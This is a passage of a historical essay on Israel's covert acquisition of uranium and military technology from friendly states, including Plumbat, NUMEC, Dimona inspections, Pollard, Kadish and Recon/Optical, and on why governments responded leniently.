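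Some West German officials quite possibly knew of the purchase in advance, but nobody has proved it. The police file could show who stopped the inquiry and what reason they gave. Any assurance from Kiesinger's government would more likely be in the papers of the chancellor's office or the foreign intelligence service.

### How long 200 tons could fuel Dimona

Two hundred tons of pure uranium oxide contain about 170 tons of uranium. How long this lasts depends on the reactor's heat output and on the burn-up, which is the heat operators draw from each ton of uranium before they remove it, measured in megawatt-days per ton. Operators who want plutonium for weapons keep the burn-up low, because uranium left in the reactor too long builds up forms of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design.

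If Dimona produced 26 megawatts of heat, close to the 24 that Israel declared, and ran for 300 days a year, it would generate 7,800 megawatt-days annually. At an assumed burn-up of 400 megawatt-days per ton, it would use 19.5 tons of uranium a year, and the cargo would last almost nine years. That rate is within Jacob Koop's range of 16 to 20 tons.

Outside analysts later suspected that Israel had raised the output well above the declared figure, which would have shortened the supply considerably:

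| Heat output | Years of fuel at 400 megawatt-days per ton | Years of fuel at 800 megawatt-days per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 26 megawatts | 8.7 | 17 |
| 40 megawatts | 5.7 | 11 |
| 70 megawatts | 3.2 | 6.5 |

The real figures would be a little lower because yellowcake is not perfectly pure and some uranium is lost in making fuel. Koop thought the reactor could supply plutonium for one or two bombs a year. At that rate, the cargo would have yielded enough plutonium for roughly nine to seventeen bombs on the assumptions in the first row, with the lower burn-up.

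The Scheersberg A's cargo was at least twice as large as the Argentine purchase of 80 to 100 tons. Together, the two would have kept Dimona running for about twelve to sixteen years at Koop's rate, which, counting from 1964, means until sometime between 1976 and 1980. If Israel had already bought 190 tons by June 1965, as a British diplomat said, the Plumbat uranium would have extended the supply into the early or middle 1980s.

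Israel's next known large purchase fits the smaller total better. According to the Wisconsin Project, Israel secretly imported 600 tons of yellowcake, three times the Scheersberg A's cargo, from South Africa beginning in the mid-1970s. It would have had less reason to buy so much if it already had enough fuel for another decade. But Israel may have been stockpiling while it had a willing seller, or running the reactor harder than Koop had assumed.

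## How governments responded when the suspect was a friend

Switzerland, the European Commission and the United States each had reason to suspect that Israel had taken nuclear material or fighter aircraft plans they were responsible for protecting. Switzerland prosecuted Frauenknecht and declared the Israeli attachés unwelcome. The Commission did not tell the public about the missing cargo for nearly nine years. American agencies investigated NUMEC several times, usually examining only one part of the case, and the Justice Department charged nobody.

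Switzerland had the easiest case to prosecute, because its suspect was a Swiss citizen who had confessed. Silence would also have harmed Switzerland, since France had trusted a Swiss firm with the engine drawings. Euratom had no confession and no police powers, and an announcement would have shown how easily a false customer could evade its checks. That may be why its officials kept quiet, though the halted West German inquiry suggests that at least one government also preferred not to pursue the matter. None of the three cases led to the trial of an Israeli official.

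The American response left much the fullest record. It is also the hardest to explain, because so many officials had a chance to act.

### The AEC keeps the FBI out

In February 1966 Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, advised Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the missing uranium did not warrant an FBI inquiry. Gilinsky believes that the commissioners were less worried about a theft than about what this powerful committee would say. They were trying to establish a private nuclear industry, and the loss showed how little control they had over the bomb material it held. When an AEC team questioned NUMEC's employees, he writes, a lawyer from the commission made sure the team took no written statements and did not pursue signs of illegal activity.

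The committee knew about the loss and had asked whether the FBI should investigate, and newspapers were writing about the missing uranium by September. But the AEC chose to describe the loss as an accounting problem. According to a 1976 FBI summary that Mattson reproduces, the bureau had decided not to intervene "under the circumstances presented by AEC". Gilinsky suspects that the FBI was also glad to avoid a technical subject it did not understand. The FBI's June interview with Shapiro covered foreign-agent registration but not the uranium.

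The AEC, which had failed to control the material, was therefore advising on whether anyone should investigate a possible crime. This was a conflict of interest even if everyone at the agency believed that the uranium had gone down the drains. CIA papers described by Courthouse News indicate that the AEC also put up with NUMEC's "sloppy" management because the company was technically better than its competitors.

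### Helms's letter and Johnson's instruction

On 2 April 1968 Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wrote to Attorney General Ramsey Clark to request a discreet investigation of Shapiro's relationship with the Israeli government. In a covering note he asked Clark to return the letter after acting on it. The FBI's deputy director, Cartha "Deke" DeLoach, had misgivings. J. Edgar Hoover approved the investigation but added by hand, "I doubt advisability of getting into this". The FBI then watched Shapiro for about a year and tapped his telephones without a warrant.

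Gilinsky writes that Helms also told President Johnson of the CIA's suspicions about NUMEC, and that Johnson replied, "Don't tell anyone else, even Rusk and McNamara", his secretaries of state and defense. The quotation comes from Carl Duckett's interview in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1978 inquiry, but Duckett connected it to a draft CIA estimate of Israel's nuclear capability. He said that Helms told him not to publish the 1968 draft, took the matter to Johnson, and later repeated the president's words to him. Duckett was therefore recounting the remark second-hand, ten years later, and the draft may or may not have mentioned uranium from Apollo.

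If Johnson did say it, he cannot have imposed a complete or lasting ban. The conversation probably took place before McNamara left the Pentagon at the end of February 1968, and Helms wrote to Clark that April. Duckett himself also told the CIA's director in 1976 that Helms had brought the case to Rusk's attention. Johnson may simply have wanted, for political or diplomatic reasons, to stop an estimate of Israel's weapons from circulating in an election year. That would not show that he was protecting Shapiro.

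Members of Congress later wondered whether Johnson had approved a transfer of uranium. Theodore Shackley, the CIA official who briefed them in 1977, said that the files available to him contained no sign of it. Duckett told the NRC's interviewers that he would have known about any such scheme and had never heard even a rumour. The CIA had its own interest in the matter, since some congressmen suspected that it had been involved too. But there is no positive evidence that Johnson approved a transfer.

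### Hoover closes the inquiry

In January 1969 the FBI's Pittsburgh office warned Hoover that interviewing Shapiro would make his associates more secretive. It added that Jewish organisations in which he was active "exert some influence in this country". In February Hoover told the AEC that the investigation was substantially complete and asked what it would do about Shapiro's security clearances and NUMEC's classified contracts.

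The AEC interviewed Shapiro in August and decided to do nothing. On 3 September Hoover wrote to Helms that further work was unlikely to produce stronger facts. He considered ending Shapiro's access to secrets the only effective remedy, and since the AEC would not do that, the FBI was stopping its active investigation.

The AEC's decision about a clearance was an odd reason to close an inquiry into whether bomb material had been stolen, because it had no bearing on that question. Closing the inquiry makes more sense if Hoover thought the case was about a man with divided loyalties. By then, no agency was responsible for investigating the possible theft. The law barred the CIA from investigating inside the United States, the FBI was studying Shapiro's contacts, and the AEC had long since concluded that bad bookkeeping explained the missing material.

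Attorney General John Mitchell opposed giving Shapiro a higher security clearance, while the AEC's commissioners objected to refusing it without due process, according to Seaborg's record of a 1978 interview. Shapiro had joined another company, Kawecki Berylco, in July 1971, and within two weeks he asked for an update on a sensitive project. Commissioner James Ramey then found him a job at Westinghouse on a reactor programme where he needed no clearance.

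The new job settled the dispute without a hearing, at which the government might have had to disclose its wiretaps or the CIA's information. It spared Shapiro a formal refusal, and writers sometimes treat it as a favour to him, but if he was innocent, it also deprived him of his best chance to answer the suspicions against him.

### What the inspectors saw at Dimona

During the same years, American scientists visited Dimona and found no sign of a weapons programme. They made eight visits between 1961 and 1969, seven of them after President Kennedy had forced Israel to accept regular inspections. American officials had already complained of a "clearly apparent lack of candor" in Israel's statements about the reactor, as Cohen and Burr (2015) show in *Israeli Cover Stories about the Dimona Reactor Dismayed Top Level Officials*.

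The papers that the two historians published in December 2024, and described in an article two months later, include full reports of the 1965 and 1966 visits and a preliminary report of the next one. Cohen and Burr set these against what Israel was really doing:

| Visit | What the Americans reported | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | No near-term possibility of a weapons programme | Israel completed its underground separation plant by 1965 |
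| 1966 | A "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium | Israel began producing weapons-grade plutonium that year |
| April 1967 | No separation plant existed or was under construction | Israel assembled two or three nuclear devices about a month later |

Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. They hid the separation plant and disguised other parts of the site as a research and training centre. The director, Emanuel Pratt, told the 1965 team that the spent fuel would probably go back to France. Israel never returned any and instead extracted plutonium from the fuel every six months.

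The inspectors also had little time. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol wanted to put off the 1965 inspection until after Israel's election that November. Washington persuaded him not to, but he allowed the team one day instead of the two it had requested, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Because the inspectors were there with Israel's consent, they could hardly search the site.

In March 1967 Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, reported that sources in Tel Aviv said Israel had finished, or was about to finish, a separation plant at Dimona and was running the reactor at full capacity for weapons. Hughes doubted their claim that Israel could assemble a bomb within six to eight weeks, but he recommended that the next American inspectors check the allegations. It is unknown whether anyone told the inspectors about them. Six weeks later, the inspectors stated without qualification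 in their preliminary report that no such plant existed.

Cohen and Burr leave open whether all American officials were fooled or some suspected the truth and preferred not to say so. In December 1960, American intelligence correctly reported that a separation plant was planned, yet later estimates treated the question as unsettled. The reason is unclear. It may have been extreme secrecy, or an analyst's reluctance to contradict scientists who had visited the site. The documents show that Israel's deception succeeded, but they are much weaker evidence that American officials colluded in it.

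The deception may also have affected the NUMEC case. In the mid-1960s, the CIA thought Dimona had no separation plant. Analysts who believed this and also thought Israel was close to a bomb had good reason to look for a foreign source of bomb material. By hiding its own plutonium, Israel may have made the theft of American uranium seem more likely.

### Nixon and Golda Meir

Johnson had also tried to use arms sales as leverage. Salt writes in an article for the Middle East Policy Council that Johnson at first sought contracts that would oblige Israel to forgo nuclear weapons, but that Israel met none of the American conditions. The Nixon administration inherited the problem in January 1969.

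That year Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ran a secret study of how to deal with Israel's progress towards the bomb. He told the president that Israeli nuclear weapons would "not be in our interest", according to Responsible Statecraft (2020). His July memorandum also contained the sentence about circumstantial evidence that Israel had illegally obtained American material by about 1965. Gilinsky notes that Nixon does not seem to have reacted. Nixon could easily have overlooked one sentence about unspecified material in a long policy paper, but Kissinger evidently thought it important enough to include.

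Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir in September. They reached an unwritten understanding, so accounts of its terms are reconstructions. According to Geronik (2018), Israel would remain vague about its nuclear status and conduct no tests. According to Gilinsky, Nixon would stop American officials from bothering Israel about its weapons, and he expected Israel's support in the Cold War, especially over Vietnam. The inspections ended that year. Cohen and Burr write that no American president has since acknowledged either the deal or the Israeli bomb.

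Hoover had closed the Shapiro inquiry only weeks before the meeting. He had called the investigation substantially complete in February, and he told Helms he was closing it because the AEC had not acted, so the timing may have been a coincidence. The understanding mattered more afterwards, because prosecutors in any trial over the NUMEC uranium would have had to explain why Israel wanted it, which would have drawn attention to the weapons that both leaders had agreed not to discuss.

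### Levi's list and Brzezinski's advice

Duckett's briefing to the NRC in February 1976 revived the case. The commission's chairman, William Anders, was so alarmed that he apologised to Duckett for letting so many people hear it, and went to the White House. On 22 April Attorney General Edward Levi sent President Ford a list of ten criminal statutes that somebody might have violated. Two suggested the unlawful removal of uranium from the plant. The last three were conspiracy, being an accessory after the fact, and misprision of felony, which means concealing knowledge of a serious crime. Mattson thinks these three referred to someone in the federal government.

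Levi considered an investigation necessary, and his list of statutes shows that the Justice Department took seriously the possibility that officials had covered up a crime, though the list was not a finding that anyone had broken the law. By August, the FBI agents on the new inquiry felt that they had been "given a job to do with none of the tools necessary to do it", according to a CIA memorandum quoted by Courthouse News.

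Before taking office, President Carter learned of the case from the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush. In April 1977 Shackley advised the CIA's deputy director, Enno Knoche, not to attend a White House meeting where the agency's sources might come up, but Knoche went anyway. On the day of the meeting, the CIA's general counsel questioned why the agency was withholding its intelligence from the FBI and ERDA, the AEC's successor.

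That summer ERDA and the NRC were about to publish figures for nuclear material missing from American plants. On 2 August Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that the next few weeks would be difficult, particularly because Secretary of State Cyrus Vance was travelling to the Middle East. The administration was trying to keep attention on ERDA's technical arguments and, if necessary, on the FBI's investigations, and "away from the CIA's information". This is the clearest statement in the released papers that diplomacy affected what the public would hear. But the plan concerned publicity, and the FBI's inquiry continued.

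On the same day, NRC staff showed two commissioners, Gilinsky and Richard Kennedy, a report, already in print, which said the commission had no evidence that anyone had ever stolen or diverted a significant amount of bomb material. Asked why the NRC could not say this, Gilinsky answered, "Because there is evidence." After some argument, they agreed to read the sentence as applying only from 1968 onwards. This made it easier to defend but excluded the years when NUMEC had lost the disputed uranium.

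The officials responsible for the sentence had not attended the CIA's briefing. One of them, Clifford Smith, took "evidence" to mean hard evidence, whereas Gilinsky meant any information that bore on the question. After the meeting, Gilinsky and Kennedy told Smith and his colleague Robert Burnett what the CIA believed. Smith still considered it speculation. According to Gilinsky, Burnett was more impressed because he had worked in intelligence and knew that intelligence officials did not reach such conclusions lightly.

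ERDA's leaders had less excuse, because Shackley had briefed three of them on 29 July, before they testified to a House subcommittee on 8 August. The Energy Department's inspector general later investigated whether they had lied. Sharing the CIA's views remained awkward, even with people entitled to hear them. In February 1978 the agency briefed the NRC in two sittings so that no more than two commissioners were present at once, because a larger meeting would have had to be recorded.

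### Four explanations for the leniency

The evidence against Shapiro was weak enough to justify not indicting him. Prosecutors had no confession, no recovered uranium and no proof that a crime had occurred, and they probably could not have used the wiretaps in court. But that does not explain why the government made so little effort to find better evidence in 1966, when witnesses' memories were fresh and the time limit for prosecution had not passed. The case was weak in 1976 partly because the AEC and the FBI had not searched harder for evidence ten years earlier.

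The CIA's need to protect its sources explains much of its behaviour, including Helms's request to have his letter back and the agency's reluctance to brief the FBI fully. It would also have made a trial difficult, since a defendant could have demanded to know how the CIA came to suspect him. But it does not explain the AEC's 1966 decision, because the CIA's suspicions date from 1968, or why the AEC interviewed Shapiro at length in 1969 without asking about the missing uranium. Newspapers had already reported the loss, so asking about it would have revealed no secret.

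Embarrassment as an explanation fits the AEC best. It also applies to the CIA, where Herbert Hetu, who handled public relations, listed NUMEC in January 1978 with the Kennedy assassination among the information requests that might damage the agency's image. But Hoover had little to be embarrassed about in 1968, and Carter's officials could have blamed their predecessors. Embarrassment therefore explains how the case began more convincingly than why later administrations kept it quiet.

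Brzezinski's advice, and probably Johnson's instruction, fit a desire to protect the relationship with Israel. The 1969 understanding fits too, and it gave later presidents a reason not to reopen the subject. But none of the released papers contains an order to drop a prosecution for Israel's sake. FBI agents expected the State and Justice departments to block a trial, but that was only a prediction.

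The CIA also had a less dramatic reason to lose interest. Duckett told the NRC's interviewers that by 1976 the diversion had become "academic" for the agency, because it believed Israel had plutonium from Dimona. Once an intelligence service is confident it knows what weapons a country has, it has much less need to find out where the first material came from.

The most likely explanation is that these reasons applied in sequence. Because the AEC was embarrassed and the FBI was uninterested, they wasted the years when an investigation had its best chance. Secrecy then kept the agencies from pooling what they knew, and every president after 1969 had diplomatic reasons to be content with a case that could not be proved.

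### Whether friendship was the reason

Gilinsky argues that better inspections and intelligence deter nobody if governments are unwilling to act on what they find, as they tend to be when the offender is a friend. He compares these governments to a victim who is reluctant to report a friend's crime.

His other examples suggest that governments hesitate whenever enforcement has serious drawbacks, not only when it would offend a friend. The United States avoided accusing India of misusing American heavy water for its 1974 bomb because Kissinger had other plans for relations with Delhi. In the 1980s it played down what it knew of Pakistan's enrichment because it wanted help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. In 1994 it offered reactors and oil to North Korea, an enemy, after a flagrant violation.

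The opposing view is that American officials would have acted if they had been able to prove something. Mattson, who believes that the uranium went to Israel, thinks the Justice Department may have declined to prosecute because it could not use the wiretaps or disclose the CIA's sources, or because of political considerations. The opposing view explains the absence of charges well, but a government does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt to question a friendly state or protest to it. The Swiss sent Israel a diplomatic note within two weeks of arresting Frauenknecht. The 42 documents in Mattson's collection include no American protest or question to Israel about the uranium.

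Friendship may have mattered most by making officials less likely to suspect a theft, before anyone had to decide whether to forgive one. If the president of a plant that had lost so much HEU had been meeting Soviet attachés, it is hard to imagine FBI agents asking him about a registration form but not about the uranium. Such contacts with Israel looked like business or charity, and often were.

Research on American policy towards friendly states that sought nuclear weapons offers the strongest challenge to the view that governments simply indulged their friends. *Keeping the bombs in the basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller, 2015) found that Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb. When it failed, it made deals to prevent further steps, such as tests, public declarations and transfers of nuclear material to other countries. On this reading, Nixon's understanding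 with Meir was an attempt to limit the damage. An Israeli test or announcement would have put the Arab states under great pressure to respond.

The visits to Dimona support part of this argument, since Washington would not have sent inspectors for eight years if it did not care about Israel's programme. It is less clear how hard Washington was willing to push. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), accepts that it did more than historians had thought, but suspects it would have gone further against less valuable countries. It could, for instance, have refused to sell Israel Phantom fighters until Israel signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another reviewer, Leopoldo Nuti, concludes that Cold War strategy took priority whenever it conflicted with non-proliferation.

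A summary of Rabinowitz's book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* describes the same deals as turning a "blind eye" to these programmes so long as the countries did not test. The descriptions are compatible, because a promise to ignore weapons that remain hidden limits the damage they do and is also a considerable favour to the country that has them.

Rabinowitz and Miller's argument is about the bomb programmes and does not settle what happened at Apollo, but it offers a reason for silence about NUMEC that has little to do with affection for Israel. Once American policy depended on keeping Israel's weapons out of public view, accusing Israel of stealing the material for them would have worked against that policy. This applies only after the bargain was made in 1969, so it does not explain why the AEC advised against an FBI inquiry in February 1966.

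## Whether Israel was a special case

The United States struck similar bargains with South Africa and Pakistan, so its lenient treatment of Israel was not unique. It is harder to say whether Israel's own conduct was unique. One view is that only a state as frightened and isolated as Israel in the 1960s would steal so boldly from its friends. Another is that friendly states take each other's secrets whenever they benefit from doing so, and Israel was one of many. American agencies came to regard Israel as the most aggressive intelligence collector among the allies, but they also described other allies doing much the same, one of them since the 1960s.

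### What set Israel apart

By June 1967 Israel had fought three wars with its neighbours, and many of its leaders believed that one defeat could end the state. A NATO member that failed to obtain a weapon could still count on its allies in a war. Israel had asked Washington for a commitment to defend it, without success, and then its main arms supplier stopped deliveries. A government in that position gains more from stolen drawings than a government that only wants to export more aircraft, and it will take greater risks to get them.

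Israel also had people abroad who wanted it to survive. Frauenknecht, a Swiss engineer, took money, but he told the court he had felt obliged to help. He probably would not have risked prison to help the Swedish arms industry. Many officials in the countries that lost the material liked Israel too, so Israeli planners had some reason to expect mild treatment.

Duncan Clarke, a scholar of American foreign policy, points out in *Israel's Economic Espionage in the United States* (1998) that no other ally on Washington's list of economic spies received American aid, and that none depended more on American intelligence for its security. A former senior intelligence official told him that "Israel can steal right and left, but we will still pump money in." His account fits the 1980s and 1990s better than the 1960s, when France was still Israel's main arms supplier.

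The French embargo only partly explains Israel's espionage. Israel founded LAKAM ten years before the embargo, when France was still a willing supplier, and kept collecting intelligence and technology in the United States long after Washington had replaced Paris as its main source of arms. In May 1985, for example, a federal grand jury charged an American, Richard Smyth, with smuggling 810 krytrons to Israel, but he fled before trial. Krytrons are fast electronic switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon.

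It is easy to overstate the role of sympathisers. In October 1995 an official of the Pentagon's security agency warned defence contractors in a memo that Israel's "strong ethnic ties" in the United States helped it to steal secrets. The Pentagon disowned the memo after the Anti-Defamation League objected, according to JTA's *Defense Department Repudiates Memo Challenging Jewish Loyalty*. The Pentagon conceded that Israel might have tried to exploit such ties, but denied that this made American Jews more susceptible than anyone else. The distinction is sensible, because a foreign service can approach a whole community even if almost nobody in it will respond. China, Taiwan and South Korea have used the same method, according to Clarke. Frauenknecht was not Jewish, so his background would not have aroused suspicion.

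### What American agencies said about other allies

The best official evidence that Israel was not the only ally spying on the United States is *Economic Espionage* (Cooper, 1996), a statement that David Cooper, a director at the GAO, submitted to the Senate intelligence committee in February 1996. It reports what the FBI and the intelligence agencies had told the GAO about five allies, which it calls Countries A to E. Country A ran "the most aggressive espionage operation against the United States of any U.S. ally". It wanted American technology for its own arms industry and to sell or trade to other countries for money, political friendship or alternative sources of arms. A country that had once lost its main supplier would be expected to want alternative sources.

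Cooper named none of the five countries. A note on the Federation of American Scientists' copy of GAO's *Economic Espionage* (1996) repeats a rumour that A was Israel, B France, C Germany and D Japan. The rumour is very likely right about Israel and France. A 1992 GAO summary of earlier testimony, also titled *Economic Espionage*, listed them with the Soviet Union as countries whose intelligence agencies had saved them billions of dollars and many years of research. Japan fits Cooper's remark that Country D had no official foreign intelligence service, but there is less evidence that Country C was Germany.

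Country B is the strongest evidence against the idea that Israel was unique. According to the intelligence agencies, its government began an "aggressive and massive" espionage effort against the United States in the 1960s. If B was France, French agents were taking American technology in the same decade that Israel bought stolen drawings of a French engine. France had no neighbours threatening to destroy it. Cooper gives a commercial explanation. Country B wanted to make its own arms, but its forces could not buy enough of them to keep the factories going, so it had to export. Stolen technology improved its weapons and saved it the cost of research.

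In the late 1980s Country B's intelligence service recruited agents in the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms. The agents were apparently stealing technical information for a struggling Country B company that also owned an American firm with classified Pentagon contracts.

The other three countries are weaker examples. Country C's intelligence service helped a domestic firm get technology for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, but was less active than B's. In Country D, private companies collected the information and the government obtained much of it. American officials had no indication that Country E's service had targeted the United States, but worried that technology reaching E would leak to third countries. Only three of the GAO's five allies therefore had intelligence services that took part, one of them on a modest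 scale.

Cooper also reported the agencies' claims without testing them. Four of his eight examples for Country A are suspicions, allegations or investigations, and nobody could check them against a named case. He wrote almost the same sentence about advanced aerospace design technology under Country A and Country D. There may have been two similar investigations, or somebody may have summarised the files carelessly.

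A broader American list supports the same conclusion. In 1997 the National Counterintelligence Center, a government body that tracked economic espionage, identified twelve countries as the main collectors, which Clarke names. Five were treaty allies of the United States: France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea. Israel, Sweden and Taiwan were friendly states without a treaty. The other four, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia, were adversaries or rivals. Allies and friendly states thus made up two-thirds of the list, though it does not show how much each of them took.

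The United States also spied on Israel, although the two countries had agreed in 1951 not to spy on each other. In the late 1980s Senator David Durenberger, a former chairman of the intelligence committee, revealed that the CIA had recruited an Israeli military officer. In 1997 the press reported that the National Security Agency had intercepted a conversation between Israeli intelligence officials. Clarke found little evidence that the United States had stolen Israel's commercial or industrial secrets. This is unsurprising, since in the 1980s Israel had much more to gain from American technology than the United States had from Israel's.

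### Four conditions for stealing from a friend

The two views are easier to reconcile if one asks when a friendly state steals instead of which state does it. The Israeli cases of the 1960s suggest four conditions:

- Need: the government believes that it lacks something important for its defence or its arms industry.
- Refusal: the owner will not supply it.
- An insider: somebody with legitimate access is willing to misuse it.
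- A low expected penalty: the government thinks the victim will respond mildly if it finds out.

An enemy usually satisfies the first two conditions at least as well as a friend. Friendship mainly affects the last two. Friendly officers and engineers visit factories, attend conferences and work on joint projects, and the victim has its own reasons to avoid a public quarrel.

The second condition, refusal, is useful only if it means that the owner had turned down a request or cut off supplies, as France did in 1967. If it meant only that the owner did not agree, every theft would meet it.

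The conditions were drawn from the 1960s cases, so they need to be tested against later ones, starting with three from the 1980s in which Israel was again the suspect and the United States was the victim.

### Jonathan Pollard

Pollard, the Navy intelligence analyst whose arrest ended LAKAM, worked for Israel from June 1984 to November 1985. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage and received a life sentence in March 1987. The Israeli state directed him. Rafi Eitan ran the operation, and Pollard's main handler was Joseph Yagur, the counsellor for scientific affairs at the Israeli consulate in New York.

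Most of what Israel asked Pollard for concerned other countries' weapons. The Director of Central Intelligence's *The Jonathan Jay Pollard Espionage Case* (1987), a damage assessment released with deletions, lists Israel's priorities as Pollard remembered them. Nuclear intelligence on the Arab states and Pakistan came first, followed by Arab chemical and other unconventional weapons, and then by Soviet aircraft, air defences and missiles. His first contact, the Israeli air force colonel Aviem Sella, told him that Israel would not ask for information on American military capabilities.

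Pollard's defenders often emphasize that limit, but Eitan did not entirely respect it. He asked for a manual on signals intelligence, for anything on American intelligence operations against Israel, and for material identifying Israeli officials who were informing the United States. Still, Pollard mainly stole intelligence rather than technology, so the case is better evidence about the conditions than about how friendly states acquire aircraft or bombs.

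Israel's leaders evidently felt they needed the intelligence. Eitan gave Pollard an alarming briefing on how Syria might quickly overrun the country and warned of a "technological Pearl Harbor", though he was also trying to motivate an agent. The American assessors may have been right that Israel would easily win the next war without Pollard's documents, but a government acts on its own estimate of the danger.

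The evidence that the United States refused to share intelligence with Israel is weaker, since the two countries had an exchange arrangement. Pollard claimed that the American delegation at a 1982 exchange conference held back material that the rules allowed it to release, but this claim comes partly from a memorandum he wrote in the hope of a lighter sentence. The United States plausibly withheld some material, as any government would, but that is a much milder refusal than an embargo.

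The Navy's security controls did little to stop Pollard. For his first large delivery, in January 1985, he filled five suitcases with classified papers and spent four or five hours moving them to his car. He told the security guard that he was taking them to another building for a project, and the guard let him leave the door open to save trouble. In 1980 a clinical psychologist had judged that Pollard might well disclose secrets carelessly but that the risk of espionage was not high.

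The assessment is most valuable for its evidence of what Pollard's handlers expected to happen if he was caught, which historians rarely learn about a spy. Pollard said that in Paris, in November 1984, the Israelis assured him that American authorities would probably not act against him, and that Israel could contain any action they did take. He said that Eitan repeated in Tel Aviv the following summer that the United States would do nothing drastic. Officers reassure agents they want to keep, so this does not prove that Eitan believed it, but he would hardly have chosen this reassurance unless it sounded credible.

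Spying on the United States proved disastrous for Pollard but hurt Israel only for a time. Clarke writes that the affair strained relations and disrupted intelligence cooperation, yet by 1998 the two countries' strategic ties were closer than ever. A government weighing the risk of stealing from a friend may therefore expect to suffer much less than its agent does.

### Ben-Ami Kadish

Yagur had another source, Ben-Ami Kadish, who was a mechanical engineer at the Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons research centre in New Jersey. Prosecutors charged that Kadish borrowed classified documents from the arsenal's library and took them home, where an Israeli consul for science affairs photographed them in the basement. The consul chose which documents Kadish would bring. The Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Disclosing National Defense Information to Israel* (2008) describes three of them.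 One concerned nuclear weapons and was marked "Restricted Data", the label for atomic secrets. Another described a modified F-15 fighter that the United States had sold to an unnamed country. The third covered the Patriot air defence missile.

The charges against Kadish were broader than his conviction. In December 2008, aged 85, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to act as an unregistered agent of Israel. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Army Employee Pleads Guilty to Acting as Israeli Agent* (2008), the court papers named Yagur and confirmed that Kadish had given him classified documents many times between about 1980 and 1985, some of them on missile defence. The department's summary of the plea does not mention the nuclear or F-15 documents. The evidence for those comes from the complaint, including Kadish's reported admission to the FBI, cited by the Los Angeles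 Times (2008), that he had passed on 50 to 100 documents about nuclear weapons, fighter jets and missiles. The admission is strong evidence, since he had little reason to invent it, but it was never tested at trial.

Israel's need for the F-15 document is fairly easy to see. Israel flew the aircraft and could learn about it openly, so the document was presumably of interest for what it showed about the other customer's version. Saudi Arabia had bought F-15s, and Israeli pilots might one day have had to fight them. The purpose of the nuclear document is much less clear. By 1980 Israel had possessed nuclear weapons for more than a decade, and an engineer could have wanted such a paper to improve a design, to make weapons safer, or just because it was available to photograph.

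Kadish's documents also come closer to meeting the second condition than Pollard's do. The F-15 paper was marked as not releasable to any foreigner, which amounts to a standing refusal. But nothing in the charges indicates that Israel had asked for it and been turned down.

*Former U.S. Army Arsenal Employee Sentenced* (2009), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that Judge William Pauley fined Kadish $50,000 in May 2009 but gave him no prison time. The offence carried up to five years in prison. Kadish's age would explain much of the lenient sentence, but not the decision to charge him with so little. Pauley remarked that the government could have brought far more serious charges and that its 23-year delay was "shrouded in mystery", according to Reuters' *US man who gave secrets to Israel spared prison*.

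### The Recon/Optical camera

In the third case, Israel was a paying customer of the American firm Recon/Optical, which contracted in October 1984 to develop an aerial camera for the Israeli air force at a fixed price of $40 million. The camera was meant to let a jet flying inside Israel photograph targets more than a hundred miles away and send the pictures to the ground within seconds. The United States government financed the whole project through its military aid.

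By mid-1985 the camera clearly could not meet the agreed specifications, and each side blamed the other. Recon proposed changes that would more than double the cost, according to JTA's *Federal Judge Rules in Favor of Israel in So-called Espionage Plot*. Israel refused to pay. In May 1986 the company stopped work and submitted its claims to arbitration, and Israel moved to recover $21.5 million in advance payments from Recon's bank.

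Recon then accused Israel of stealing its designs. Clarke, who gives the fullest account, writes that Recon's guards caught three Israeli air force officers with 50,000 pages of technical documents, and that for at least a year the officers had used visiting rights in the contract to copy papers and pass them to El Op, an Israeli competitor. Israel denied the charge, said it had obtained its information legally, and called the affair a commercial dispute.

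Several authorities looked at the quarrel and seem to contradict each other:

| Authority | What it decided or said | Bearing on the alleged theft |
|---|---|---|
| US attorney in Chicago, summer 1986 | No criminality found so far | An "evaluation", not a full investigation |
| Federal district court, September 1986 | Israel could draw on the bank guarantee | None |
| Federal appeals court, 1987 | Upheld the district court | None |
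| Arbitration panel, later | Israel had to pay $3 million for "perfidious" illegal acts | Found against Israel |

Most of the apparent contradiction arises because the appeals court, the US attorney and the arbitrators were asked to decide different things. Winter (1987), in *Recon/Optical, Inc. v. Government of Israel*, wrote for the appeals court that there was "no evidence that Israel has acted in bad faith". He was discussing whether Israel had caused the company to default in order to collect the money, and the ruling does not mention stolen documents, so it does not clear Israel of taking them. *No Criminality in Israeli Case, U.S. Aide Says*, in the Los Angeles Times, shows that the US attorney, Anton Valukas, had spoken only weeks after assigning a lawyer to the matter. The arbitrators had the most time and heard the dispute itself.

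Israel's explanation has some support, because Recon made its accusation public when it was losing a dispute over $21.5 million and a charge of espionage could help its case. The arbitration award is still good evidence that officers of a friendly state copied far more than the contract allowed. Clarke's account is second-hand, and he is more tentative about the result, writing that the stolen optics "apparently" helped Israel build its Ofek-3 reconnaissance satellite.

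The four conditions fit this case imperfectly. Israel needed the camera, but nobody had refused to supply it, since Recon was trying to sell Israel one. The company did withhold the knowledge of how to make one. The copying apparently began around 1985, when the project was already in trouble, and the Israelis may have wanted a second source in case the project failed. They may equally have wanted to stop buying from abroad, as Recon's president, Larry Larson, alleged.

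Recon also had no traitor on its staff. The visiting officers count as insiders, but a company that watched only its own employees would have missed them. General Dynamics had a similar problem in the early 1980s. After it caught Israelis removing classified F-16 blueprints from its Texas plant, it moved the Israelis to a separate building outside, according to a defence official whom Clarke interviewed.

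The $3 million penalty was less than a tenth of the contract price and probably far less than the value of the designs. Clarke writes that Recon barely escaped bankruptcy. The company asked the Illinois delegation in Congress for help but got none.

### How well the conditions hold

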